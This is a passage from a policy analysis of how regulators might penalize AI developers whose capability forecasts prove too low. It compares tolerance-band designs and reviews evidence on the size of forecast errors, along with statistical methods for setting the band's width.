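which is the earlier formula with the width of the band, $b$, taken off each miss. This comes to about $1 million for the honest developer, down from $19 million without a band.

A harsher design, with a cliff, still exempts misses inside the band but charges a developer that passes the edge for the whole miss. The model that scored 85 would cost its developer the full $100 million. The honest developer's expected penalty is about $5 million. At the edge of the band, one extra hundredth of a point adds $79 million to the penalty. Two competent testers can easily differ by a point on the same model, so every result near the edge would probably end in a dispute about the test.

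A legislator could also phase the charge in. Medicare Part D, the US program under which private insurers sell prescription drug coverage, works this way. Each insurer bids its expected costs in advance, and Medicare later compares the bid with what the insurer spent. "Risk corridors" determine how they share the difference (Hayes, 2019). The insurer keeps the gain or absorbs the loss on the first 5%, splits the next 5% equally with Medicare, and keeps or absorbs 20% of anything beyond 10%. An insurer that expected to spend $100 million and spent $90 million would keep $7.5 million and return $2.5 million. An AI version might charge nothing for the first 10 points of a miss, half the rate for the next 10 and the full rate after that.

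### Three zones

A hybrid rule could combine a tolerance band with fault-based and strict liability. Small misses would carry no penalty, medium ones would lead to an inquiry into fault, and large ones would bring a financial penalty whether or not the inquiry found fault.

Bank regulators already judge forecasts in three zones. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank capital, each day a bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors then count the days, out of the past 250, on which it lost more than that. With up to four such days, the bank is in the green zone and faces no penalty. With five to nine, it is in the amber zone, and the multiplier that sets its required capital rises from 1.5 to between 1.70 and 1.92. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 2 and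 the supervisor may forbid the bank to use its model.

An accurate model would produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If exceptions are independent, it would land in the amber zone or worse about 11% of the time, and in the red zone about one time in 4,000. The Basel Committee accepts that accurate models can produce amber results, but considers inaccurate models the more likely source. The bank must document and explain every exception, even in the green zone.

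An AI regulator would have one result per model, so its zones would have to depend on the size of the miss. Suppose misses of up to 12 points carry no penalty, misses of 12 to 24 points lead to an inquiry, and each point beyond 24 costs $4 million regardless of fault. An honest declaration of 60 would then lead to no action 84% of the time, an inquiry 14% of the time and an automatic charge 2% of the time. With 10 to 30 models a year, the regulator would examine roughly two to five, compared with half of them if every miss led to an inquiry. If the inquiry always cleared honest and careful developers, they would pay an average of about $0.4 million per model.

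The deterrent effect depends on what a developer loses when the inquiry finds it at fault. If the developer pays only for the points beyond the free zone, honesty costs it less than dishonesty only when the regulator can prove fault in more than six cases out of ten. If it loses the free zone and pays for the whole miss, the regulator needs to prove fault in only about one case in four.

### How developers use up a known band

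Under a deductible-style band, the developer chooses its declaration to minimize the sum of its obligations and its expected penalty,

$$K(d) = c\,d + p\,E[(m-d-b)^+]$$

Write $t = d + b$ for the score at which the charges begin. The cost becomes

$$K = c\,t + p\,E[(m-t)^+] - c\,b$$

The first two terms are the developer's costs without a band, with $t$ in place of the declaration, so their minimum is still at about 68. The last term is a saving that the developer can't change. The developer therefore wants charges to begin at about 68, and with a 19.7-point band it gets that by declaring 68 − 19.7, or about 48.

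The expected penalty returns to $7 million and the chance of paying one to 25%, the same as without the band. The developer saves $19.7 million in obligations. If each point that nobody prepared for causes $4 million of harm, expected harm rises from about $7 million to about $51 million.

| Design | Bill for a 25-point miss | Expected penalty if it declares 60 | Cheapest declaration | Expected penalty there |
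|---|---|---|---|---|
| No band | $100M | $19.1M | 68 | $7.2M |
| Deductible of 19.7 points | $21M | $1.0M | 48 | $7.2M |
| Free to 10 points, half rate to 20, full rate above | $40M | $3.2M | 54 | $7.7M |
| Cliff at 19.7 points | $100M | $5.0M | 59 | $5.8M |

The cliff discourages low declarations much better, because a developer that lowers its declaration moves closer to a $79 million jump in the penalty. The developer ends up declaring 59, close to the honest forecast, only by luck. If obligations cost $2 million per point, it would declare about 53.

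The result for the deductible rests on several assumptions:

- The developer minimizes its costs and attaches no value to honesty as such.
- The regulator fixes the width of the band in points before the developer declares.
- Obligations follow the declared score, at the same cost for every point.
- Nobody penalizes the understatement itself.

A developer that fears a large bill has about as much reason to shift its declaration as a bolder one, because the shift lowers its total cost by $19.7 million in every possible outcome. Keeping the band's width secret also does little to discourage the shift. If the developer knew only that the width was around 19.7 points, with a standard deviation of 5, it would declare 49 instead of 48.

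The regulator could cancel the shift by basing obligations on the declared score plus the 20-point band, so that a developer declaring 48 would have the duties that apply at 68. But a developer that honestly declared 60 would then have to prepare for 80, so the band would not protect anyone.

The first assumption is probably the weakest. Some companies would declare what they believed, out of habit or concern for their reputation, and the band would fully protect them. It would also give their less scrupulous competitors lighter duties.

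### Appliances and drug plans

Manufacturers of household appliances have done something similar. EU energy rules require them to declare figures such as power consumption. Authorities checking those figures allow a margin, typically 10%, because laboratories' equipment differs. According to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2282* (2016), some manufacturers and importers used that margin to set their declared values. A manufacturer whose product drew 105 watts could declare 100 and still pass.

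The regulation amended 25 sets of product rules to stop this. It reserves the margin for the authorities and bars a manufacturer from declaring values more favorable than its own measurements. A manufacturer that does so fails, even if its product would pass the authority's test.

However, the European Commission left three lighting regulations unchanged. Industry data had shown that many lamp types would disappear from the market if their makers could no longer use the margin. Removing a tolerance can be expensive once an industry has planned around it, and an AI regulator should expect the same.

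The Medicare evidence is less clear. MedPAC's *Sharing risk in Medicare Part D* (2015), a report by the commission that advises Congress on the program, found that about three-quarters of the insurers' parent companies had to return money each year from 2009 to 2013, for a total of $700 million to $1.1 billion a year. Honest errors should go both ways, but MedPAC saw "consistent patterns rather than the randomness" it would expect. *Sharing risk in Part D* (2015), a set of MedPAC slides, reports that actual costs were often 90% of the bids or lower, which is beyond the free 5%. That fits the incentive, because an insurer also keeps half of the next slice of savings.

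The insurers' gains have other possible explanations. Actuaries told MedPAC that drug spending was very uncertain, and each insurer's bid is only one of many that determine what Medicare pays. The Wall Street Journal claimed that insurers had gained $9 billion by overestimating costs, but the consultancy Wakely blamed flaws in how Medicare's formulas compare bids with spending. High bids also raise premiums and drive customers away, whereas an AI developer would not lose customers by understating its forecast. The appliance case is better evidence, because a regulator identified the practice there and changed the law in response.

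### A band around a threshold

Tolerance bands do more damage when obligations begin at a threshold. Suppose a developer honestly forecasts 72, and any declaration of 65 or more triggers a flat $30 million in obligations.

Without a band, the developer would face about $36 million in expected penalties for declaring just under 65. Accepting the obligations costs $30 million and lets it declare 100, which rules out any penalty, so it accepts them. With the 19.7-point band, the expected penalties for declaring just under 65 fall to about $3.6 million, so the developer saves more than $26 million by understating.

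The band lets a wide range of developers avoid the obligations. Without it, a developer accepts them if it expects a score of about 70 or more. With it, a developer accepts them only if it expects about 89 or more, again a shift of 19.7 points. Every developer that expects a score between about 70 and 89 would train a model well past the threshold without the safeguards.

The band does have the advantage of making an honest forecast less expensive. Without it, a developer that declared its real forecast of 72 would pay the $30 million plus an expected penalty of $19 million, so it would rather declare 100. With the band, it would pay about $31 million in total. Developers that accept the obligations anyway would then lose little by declaring their real forecasts, and the regulator could tell a forecast of 72 from one of 95.

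### Stopping the shift

One possible remedy is for the regulator to measure the band from an outside forecast of each planned model's score, supplied by a panel of experts or by pooling several companies' forecasts. If the penalty depended only on the outside forecast while the obligations still depended on the declaration, the developer would declare zero. A better rule would grant the band only to developers that declare a score at least as high as the outside forecast.

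In the example, the developer's cheapest option is to repeat the panel's forecast whenever that forecast is between about 48 and 75. If the panel forecast 60, the developer would declare 60 and expect to pay about $61 million in total. The regulator would then learn nothing from the developer, which has seen small-scale results that the panel probably hasn't.

Averaging misses over several models cancels out bad luck but not understatement, so the tolerance band can be narrower. The average of four independent misses has a spread of 6 points instead of 12, so a band with the same one-in-twenty false-penalty rate need only be 9.9 points wide. The developer would still exploit the band, but it would declare only about 6 points below its honest forecast if the regulator judged four models together, and about 4 points below with nine, compared with nearly 12 for a single model.

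At two models a year, collecting results from nine models takes four and a half years, and matching a bank's 250 observations would take 125. Averaging also doesn't remove industry-wide surprises. If they accounted for half of the variance in misses and lasted for the whole period, the band could never be narrower than about 14 points, however many models the regulator averaged.

The appliance rule suggests penalizing the understatement directly. An AI developer has no finished product to measure when it makes its declaration, but its internal forecast can replace the manufacturer's measurements. The regulator would charge the developer for each point by which the declaration fell below that forecast, and the tolerance band would apply only to the rest of the miss.

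The charge wouldn't have to be large. With the band in place, a developer that lowers its declaration from 60 to 59 saves $1 million in obligations, while its expected penalty rises by about $0.2 million. An expected charge of $0.8 million per point would therefore remove the gain. A charge of $4 million per point would achieve this if the regulator proved one understatement in five.

This calculation assumes that the regulator checks files whether or not the model exceeded the band. If it checked them only after a miss of more than 19.7 points, it would see about one in twenty files from honest developers and not many more from developers that understated slightly. The charge would then have to be about $16 million per point, even if every file revealed the truth. With 10 to 30 declarations a year, checking all of them looks feasible, although it would still be difficult to prove what a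 company believed.

The regulator could also widen the band for developers that can document unusual uncertainty, such as those trying an untested training method. Experts at the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC recommended something similar for appliance testing, according to the environmental group ECOS. They proposed setting the margin equal to the measured uncertainty of the test, to balance realistic declarations against the risk of wrongly accusing a manufacturer.

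A manufacturer can't choose a test's uncertainty, but a developer can gain by overstating the spread of its forecasts. Each extra point of band is worth $1 million to the developer, so if the band is always 1.645 times the spread, persuading the regulator that the spread is 18 points instead of 12 would gain it almost $10 million. The same rule reverses the incentive to forecast well. A developer that halves its spread from 12 points to 6 loses about $2.2 million per model, whereas under strict liability it would save $7.6 million.

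Bank rules offer a partial precedent for giving wider tolerance bands to models that are hard to forecast. The Basel Committee lets a bank disregard an exception caused by a risk that it can't model, but only if the bank already had to hold more capital against that risk than it lost. Similarly, a developer could have a wider band if it also prepared for the extra points. If that preparation cost the same $1 million per point as the penalty, the developer would gain nothing by exaggerating its uncertainty. A developer with an unpredictable model would also have safeguards in place for a high score.

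Of these remedies, checking every model's internal files seems the most promising, because it discourages understatement while still using what the developer knows. Averages would be a useful check on this, since a company that kept two sets of forecasts would still have a run of misses.

### The EU's 30% margin on compute

EU guidance on AI already contains a tolerance, but it applies to training compute. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models let a provider estimate compute by any method, as long as the estimate is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin is there because precise figures are hard to get, for example before training is complete. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, lists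 the margin among the details specified in the final version.

The margin differs from a tolerance band in two ways. It concerns what the provider believed when it made the estimate, so an estimate that turns out 40% too low is not automatically a breach. It also doesn't excuse crossing a legal threshold. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 operations and then uses 1.1 × 10^25, its estimate was within the margin, but it has passed the 10^25 threshold and must notify the Commission.

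Compute is an input, and measuring it doesn't show in advance how capable a model will be. The hardware-based method in the European Commission's guidelines calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. Its guidelines set no margin for the benchmark forecasts that providers file when they contest a classification.

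By a rough calculation, a compute margin covers little of the uncertainty. Suppose a model fails 40% of the tasks on a test, and its failure rate is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.3 (an invented exponent). Using 30% more compute than planned would cut the failure rate to 37%, a gain of 3 points, but the spread of forecasts in the example is 12 points.

Copying the 30% figure into a capability rule would also work badly on a test with a maximum score of 100. A developer that declared 77 or more could never exceed the band, because 130% of 77 is above the maximum. Developers with lower forecasts would understate them to use up much of the margin, as they would with a fixed one, and the developer in the example would declare about 54.

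## How far honest capability forecasts have missed

The running example assumes that honest forecasts miss with a standard deviation of 12 points, a figure from one survey in which people predicted AI test scores about a year ahead. Statistical forecasts from early 2025 missed by a similar amount. But both sets of forecasts were for the best score any company would reach by a certain date, while a penalty would apply to one company's private forecast for one model. Hardly any companies have published forecasts for their own models along with the outcomes.

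### A survey of end-of-2025 scores

Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the best scores on five AI tests at the end of 2025. Most respondents had five years' experience in AI or less. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Test | Median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 | Miss |
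|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | +20.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the results beat the median forecast by 6.6 points on average. The typical size of a miss, whatever its direction, is the root-mean-square:

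$$\sqrt{\frac{7.1^2 + 20.0^2 + 12.6^2 + 0.7^2}{4}} \approx 12.3$$

This is where the example's 12 points come from. RE-Bench doesn't enter the calculation because its scores aren't percentages.

Four misses are too few for a reliable estimate. Cybench accounts for two-thirds of the sum of squares, and without it the result would be 8.4. If misses follow a bell curve, these four are consistent with a true spread of about 7 to 35 points. The average miss of +6.6 is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 6 points.

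For each test, between 127 and 149 respondents also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five tests, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it. The share was lowest for Cybench, at 70%, and was 86% or 87% for SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and RE-Bench. People who forecast AI scores can apparently judge their own uncertainty fairly well, which matters if a regulator wants developers to state their own ranges. But all the respondents were forecasting the same five results, so this is a much smaller test of their judgment than the number of ranges suggests.

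The accuracy of a forecast also depended heavily on its date. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. A developer that declared a score a few days before such a jump could look careless only because of the timing.

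AI Digest also asked about risk levels, which are closer to the tiers that trigger legal duties. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance of the same change for model autonomy. The median forecast was 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three ratings went up. A 30% event isn't surprising on its own, but Epoch AI found that many respondents had specifically doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. A developer with the same doubts could honestly declare a tier that turned out too low.

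### Six ways to extrapolate

Pimpale and colleagues used formulas instead of opinions. They began with one of two inputs, either the compute used to train a model or the date of its release. The simplest methods fit an S-shaped curve directly from the input to a benchmark score. The others go through an intermediate measure of general ability:

$$z = c\,x + d, \qquad y = \sigma(e\,z + f)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the general ability, $y$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve. The numbers $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ are fitted to past models.

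They tried two measures of general ability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The other, called PC-1, is the single number that best summarizes a model's results across many benchmarks. They used each of the two inputs directly and through each measure, which made six methods.

To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 existing models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models that were the best of their time. The table gives the root-mean-square errors on six benchmarks, converted to percentage points.

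| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The six errors average 12 points, but a real forecast's error would probably be larger. Some of the test periods covered only two months, while a developer may have to declare a score much further ahead. The methods were also tested on few leading models, so their ranking could easily change.

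Release date predicted capability better than compute did when the forecasting method used an intermediate measure. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. This is a difficulty for a rule that relies on a developer's knowledge of its own training run, because compute is what the developer knows best in advance.

For their real forecasts, they predicted Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. This was the second-best method, but they used it because companies no longer publish the compute behind most leading models, and nearly all of those models have an Elo rating. Assuming the best available harnesses, they forecast scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for January 2026. Compared with actual scores at the end of 2025, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was 6 points too high and the Cybench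 forecast was 16 points too low.

The survey's medians missed by −7 and +20 points on the same tests, so the errors seem to depend more on the test than on who makes the forecast or how. Many companies were already optimizing their models for SWE-bench Verified, and the models Epoch AI had tested could together solve only 87% of its problems. Cybench had received far less attention, which left more room for a jump. An outside panel would probably have made the same mistakes as the developers, which weakens the case for judging developers' forecasts against a panel's.

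On RE-Bench, the formula did much worse than the survey. It predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and a score of 1, which matches human experts, around December 2026. By the end of 2025 the best model had already scored 1.13, although on only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low, because most of their data came from before models began to use much more computing time while answering. Their 95% interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it included the early result.

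Their forecasts for their own deliberately simple harness are harder to check, because nobody seems to have published results for newer models in it.

### Do forecasters expect too little?

Several other records suggest that experts underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts between 20 November and 20 December 2025 for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and to reach 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 forecast is already at least 19 percentage points too low.

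That miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader noted in a comment on the post that the set has only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than the earlier leading models had solved between them. Each problem is worth almost 7 points. A study the institute released in September 2025 also found that both subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

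The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts may also prove too low. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted the longest task, as measured by METR, that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was about an eighth of a doubling below the experts'. If the figure doubles once more by the end of the year, the experts' forecast will have been too low by about 0.9 doublings.

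Some well-known forecasters have instead overestimated progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that included a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The best actual score was 74.5%, 10.5 points lower. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure also depends on the method, since the median across individual predictions was 84%.

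The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, reported in a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where her forecast was too low and o3 arrived about a week after she registered it. For the end of 2026, she forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours.

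By early March that forecast already looked clearly too low to her. In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she graded ten more predictions of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, five she had thought about 80% likely and five about 20% likely. She concluded that models were reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, with several systems getting perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but video and organizing events were roughly on track. The grades depend partly on judgment, and she used two AI models to help make them.

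A regulator couldn't correct for bias by adding 6.6 points to every forecast, because the same person can be too optimistic one year and too cautious the next. But if developers' honest forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average and kept a 12-point spread, about 71% of their models would exceed the declared score instead of half. At the invented rate of $4 million per point, a developer that declared its honest forecast of 60 would expect to pay about $35 million instead of $19 million.

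Broad averages seem easier to forecast than single tests. Cotra predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks, would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it would reach about 168 by the end of the year. A declaration based on a group of tests would probably have a smaller spread than one based on Cybench alone, but would show less clearly which dangerous ability had exceeded its forecast.

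### Forecasting a single training run

A developer knows much more about its model than survey respondents do. It has results from smaller runs, and once training starts it can watch the model improve. Several recent papers examine how much this information improves forecasts, mostly with open models much smaller than the ones a penalty would cover.

The evidence on forecasting from small runs is mixed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a formula with only two fitted numbers accurately describes how test accuracy grows with the training budget when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. The experiments covered models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from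 small models unreliable. These findings are compatible if the formula works within one training recipe but fails when the recipe changes, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

Forecasts are much more accurate once part of the training run is visible. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on public records of open models and had it predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a conventional curve. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is roughly 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 12 in the example. But the network extends a record of training that has already begun, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a developer could forecast before training starts.

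A larger study, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested this kind of mid-run forecast on 682 real training runs. Eleven language models and a range of statistical methods predicted the rest of each run from its first 20%, along with its settings, description and code. The study scored skill on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means a perfect forecast.

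On loss curves, which track how well a model predicts text, the best language model had a forecasting skill of 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. On 211 runs uploaded by ordinary users, which had sparse records, the best forecaster scored 0.31. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the progress of leading models, so its low predictability suggests that their final scores will be hard to forecast.

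Chance had little effect on final loss in a series of runs that differed only in their random starting point, where the standard deviation was 0.006. One change to the code raised the loss by 0.116, and the best model, given a description of the change, predicted 0.098. Surprises in loss therefore seem to come mainly from design choices, which a careful team can study. Zhao and colleagues also found that showing a model the complete curves of three related past runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%, whereas giving it tools and more time helped little. A company that keeps good records of its own runs should be able to forecast better than one that doesn't, so record-keeping is something concrete to check under a carelessness standard.

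These results would matter most for a rule that let developers raise their declarations during training. A developer revising at the 20% mark would have good information about pretraining loss but little about gains from reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues warn that their selected runs came mostly from large, well-documented projects, so typical runs would probably be harder to forecast.

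### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities emerge abruptly while a model's loss falls smoothly, which could produce forecast misses far larger than a bell curve would suggest. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when one such ability, called induction, would appear. Induction means noticing that a pattern occurred earlier in a text and continuing it the same way.

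Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer language models with the same settings but different random starting points. In every model, a simpler internal mechanism that looks back at the previous word formed before induction appeared. Its timing predicted when induction would appear, with a median lead of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models just as well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

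Howe set error margins using half of the models and checked them on the other half, where they contained the true time in all 15 cases. Without changing the rule, Howe then tested it on a wider model, where the margins contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs, and on a different artificial language, where they did so in 9 of 10.

The rule was more fragile than those results suggest. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, two basic training settings, the gap between the signal and the ability more than doubled. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one, in which the ability takes about 1.19 times as long to appear as the signal, and this version passed a test on five new runs. In another artificial language, where the early mechanism was useful for a different reason, the signal alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs that Howe had designed to prevent induction from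 developing. Adding a second signal removed the false alarms.

This is weak evidence about large models. Howe is the paper's only author, registered the predictions in a personal code repository, and studied one ability in small models. The method also needs a known early sign of the ability, which Howe says most abilities of concern lack. Even if it worked at full scale, the warning would come during training and would predict when an ability would appear, not how well the model would score. A developer might amend its declaration in response, but couldn't use the warning to prepare the original.

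### What developers have published

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an early attempt to forecast a named model's performance. The company had designed its training system to behave predictably at different scales. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, its researchers closely predicted GPT-4's final loss and its pass rate on a set of short programming problems. They found other abilities harder to predict. OpenAI planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large training runs, but neither it nor any other leading company seems to have published a set of such forecasts alongside the results.

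A success that a company reports afterwards is weak evidence about typical errors, because companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts. A forecast registered in public before training avoids this problem. Marin, an open project for building AI models, registered such a forecast in spring 2026 for a model with 129 billion parameters. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 before launching the run and that the finished model did better.

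Marin's forecast has most of what a declaration would need. It named a run, gave a single number and was dated before training began. But it predicted loss, not a test score, and the run used about a hundredth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. One run also can't show how much the errors in such forecasts vary.

### From public forecasts to a developer's own

The spread of developers' private forecasts could be larger or smaller than 12 points. It might be larger because the best score in an industry is steadier than any one company's score. Suppose five companies each release a model, and each score has an independent 12-point spread around its forecast. The highest of the five scores then has a spread of only about 8 points, because a good model from one company makes up for a disappointing one from another. By the same arithmetic, a 12-point spread in the best score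 would mean a spread of about 18 points for a single company. Surprises that affect the whole industry would narrow this gap, since they move all five scores together.

A survey median also evens out the mistakes of hundreds of people, while a developer's forecast comes from one team, whose members may share the same assumptions.

Other differences point to a smaller spread. The survey respondents were looking about a year ahead, while a developer might declare a score only six months before the test. If errors build up like random steps, they grow with the square root of time, so a 12-point spread at one year becomes about 8.5 points at six months. Developers can also use their small-scale results, and they know which methods they plan to try. It is unclear how much this helps before training begins, because the most accurate forecasts, such as those of Hu and colleagues, come from runs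 already under way.

AI Digest's respondents had no legal duties or penalties to avoid, so their answers are probably honest, but they may have spent little time on them. Developers' declarations under a penalty would rarely match their honest forecasts, so even a long public record of declarations wouldn't reveal how widely those forecasts miss. The regulator would need the internal forecasts behind the declarations.

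The dates companies estimate under the EU's Code of Practice can't replace those forecasts. Without the internal records, a figure between 6 and 18 points is a reasonable guess for a test whose scores are still far from the maximum, and 12 is a convenient middle value.

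## Setting the error margin from the spread of honest forecasts

A tolerance band has to be wide enough that honest developers are rarely penalized for bad luck, but every extra point of width also protects developers that understate their forecasts. The right width depends on the spread of honest forecasts, which is probably between 6 and 18 points. A regulator that knew the spread exactly could set the band by multiplying it by a fixed factor. In practice, the regulator would have few past forecasts to learn from, and developers would have an incentive to distort them.

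### From past misses to a band

The regulator first collects the errors in past honest forecasts. For each earlier model, it takes the middle estimate in the developer's internal files from before training and subtracts it from the measured score. It uses internal files rather than public declarations because a developer that faces a penalty rarely declares what it expects. The record also has to cover every model that finished training. Developers probably shelve more of the models that disappoint them, so a record of released models alone would make forecasts look too low.

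The estimates also have to predate the results, because a curve fits the data used to draw it better than it fits new data. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) warns that error margins based on the fit to the original data can cover a far smaller share of outcomes than stated.

The regulator then chooses a false-penalty rate and sets the band at the matching percentile of the misses. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of misses fall below, so a band of that width penalizes 5% of honest forecasts. If misses follow a bell curve centered on zero, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above zero. With a known spread of 12 points, the band is

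$$b = 1.645 \times 12 \approx 19.7$$

which is the 19.7-point band of the running example.

### The price of having four misses

That calculation treats the spread as known and the average miss as zero. A regulator using the four percentage scores in the AI Digest survey would have to estimate both. For those scores, the average miss is 6.55 points, and the standard deviation around it is 12.08 points.

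The right tool is a prediction limit, a value that the next observation should stay below with a chosen probability, after allowing for error in both estimates:

$$\bar{x} + t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the past misses, $s$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is how many there are. The multiplier $t$ replaces 1.645. It comes from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve because a spread estimated from a few numbers may be much too small. For four misses and a 5% false-penalty rate, $t$ is 2.353, so the limit is

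$$6.55 + 2.353 \times 12.08 \times \sqrt{1.25} \approx 38.3$$

The small sample accounts for about 12 of those 38 points. If the regulator simply multiplied the estimated spread by 1.645 and added the estimated average, it would set a 26-point band, and honest developers would exceed it about 12% of the time on average, not 5%.

A 38-point band is close to useless. On a test with a maximum score of 100, a developer that declared 62 or more could never exceed it. If the true spread is 12 points and forecasts are unbiased, the band would catch a 20-point understatement about 6% of the time. The band may even be too narrow. Epoch AI notes that scores on these tests are correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability, so four misses may contain less information than four independent ones would.

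### A limit without the bell curve

Conformal prediction can set the error margin without assuming that forecast errors follow a particular distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) traces the method to decades of work by Vovk and collaborators. If a regulator has 19 past honest misses and the same process produces a new one, the new miss is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a one-in-20 chance of being the largest. If the regulator sets the margin equal to the largest of the 19 past misses, it will therefore penalize an honest developer at most 5% of the time.

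The general rule, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives it, is to sort the $n$ past errors and take the one in position

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the false-penalty rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Adding 1 to $n$ makes room for the new miss, and it makes the guarantee exact even for small samples. With 18 past misses and a 5% rate, the rule asks for the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist. The minimum is therefore 19 misses for a 5% rate, 9 for 10% and 99 for 1%. Four misses support only a 20% rate, and the limit is then the largest of them, the 20-point miss on Cybench.

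The table compares the two methods at a 5% rate, for past misses that average zero with a standard deviation of 12. The conformal figures are averages for errors that follow a bell curve.

| Past misses | Prediction limit | Conformal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.6 | none |
| 10 | 23.1 | none |
| 19 | 21.3 | 22.1 |
| 99 | 20.0 | 20.1 |

With 10 to 30 declarations a year across the industry, a regulator could collect 19 misses in one or two years. A single company with two models a year would need almost ten years.

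The conformal guarantee is an average over all the records the regulator might have had. With only 19 misses, there is about a 13% chance that the largest is so small that the actual rate of false penalties exceeds 10%.

The guarantee is also an average over developers. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that no method can promise the same coverage in every individual case without assumptions about the data. Suppose half of all developers forecast with a spread of 6 points and half with a spread of 18. A 23-point band would penalize 5% of honest forecasts overall, but nearly all of those penalties would fall on the developers with the wider spread, who would be penalized for one model in ten. That seems reasonable if their forecasts are worse because they are sloppy, but harsh if it is because they are trying new methods.

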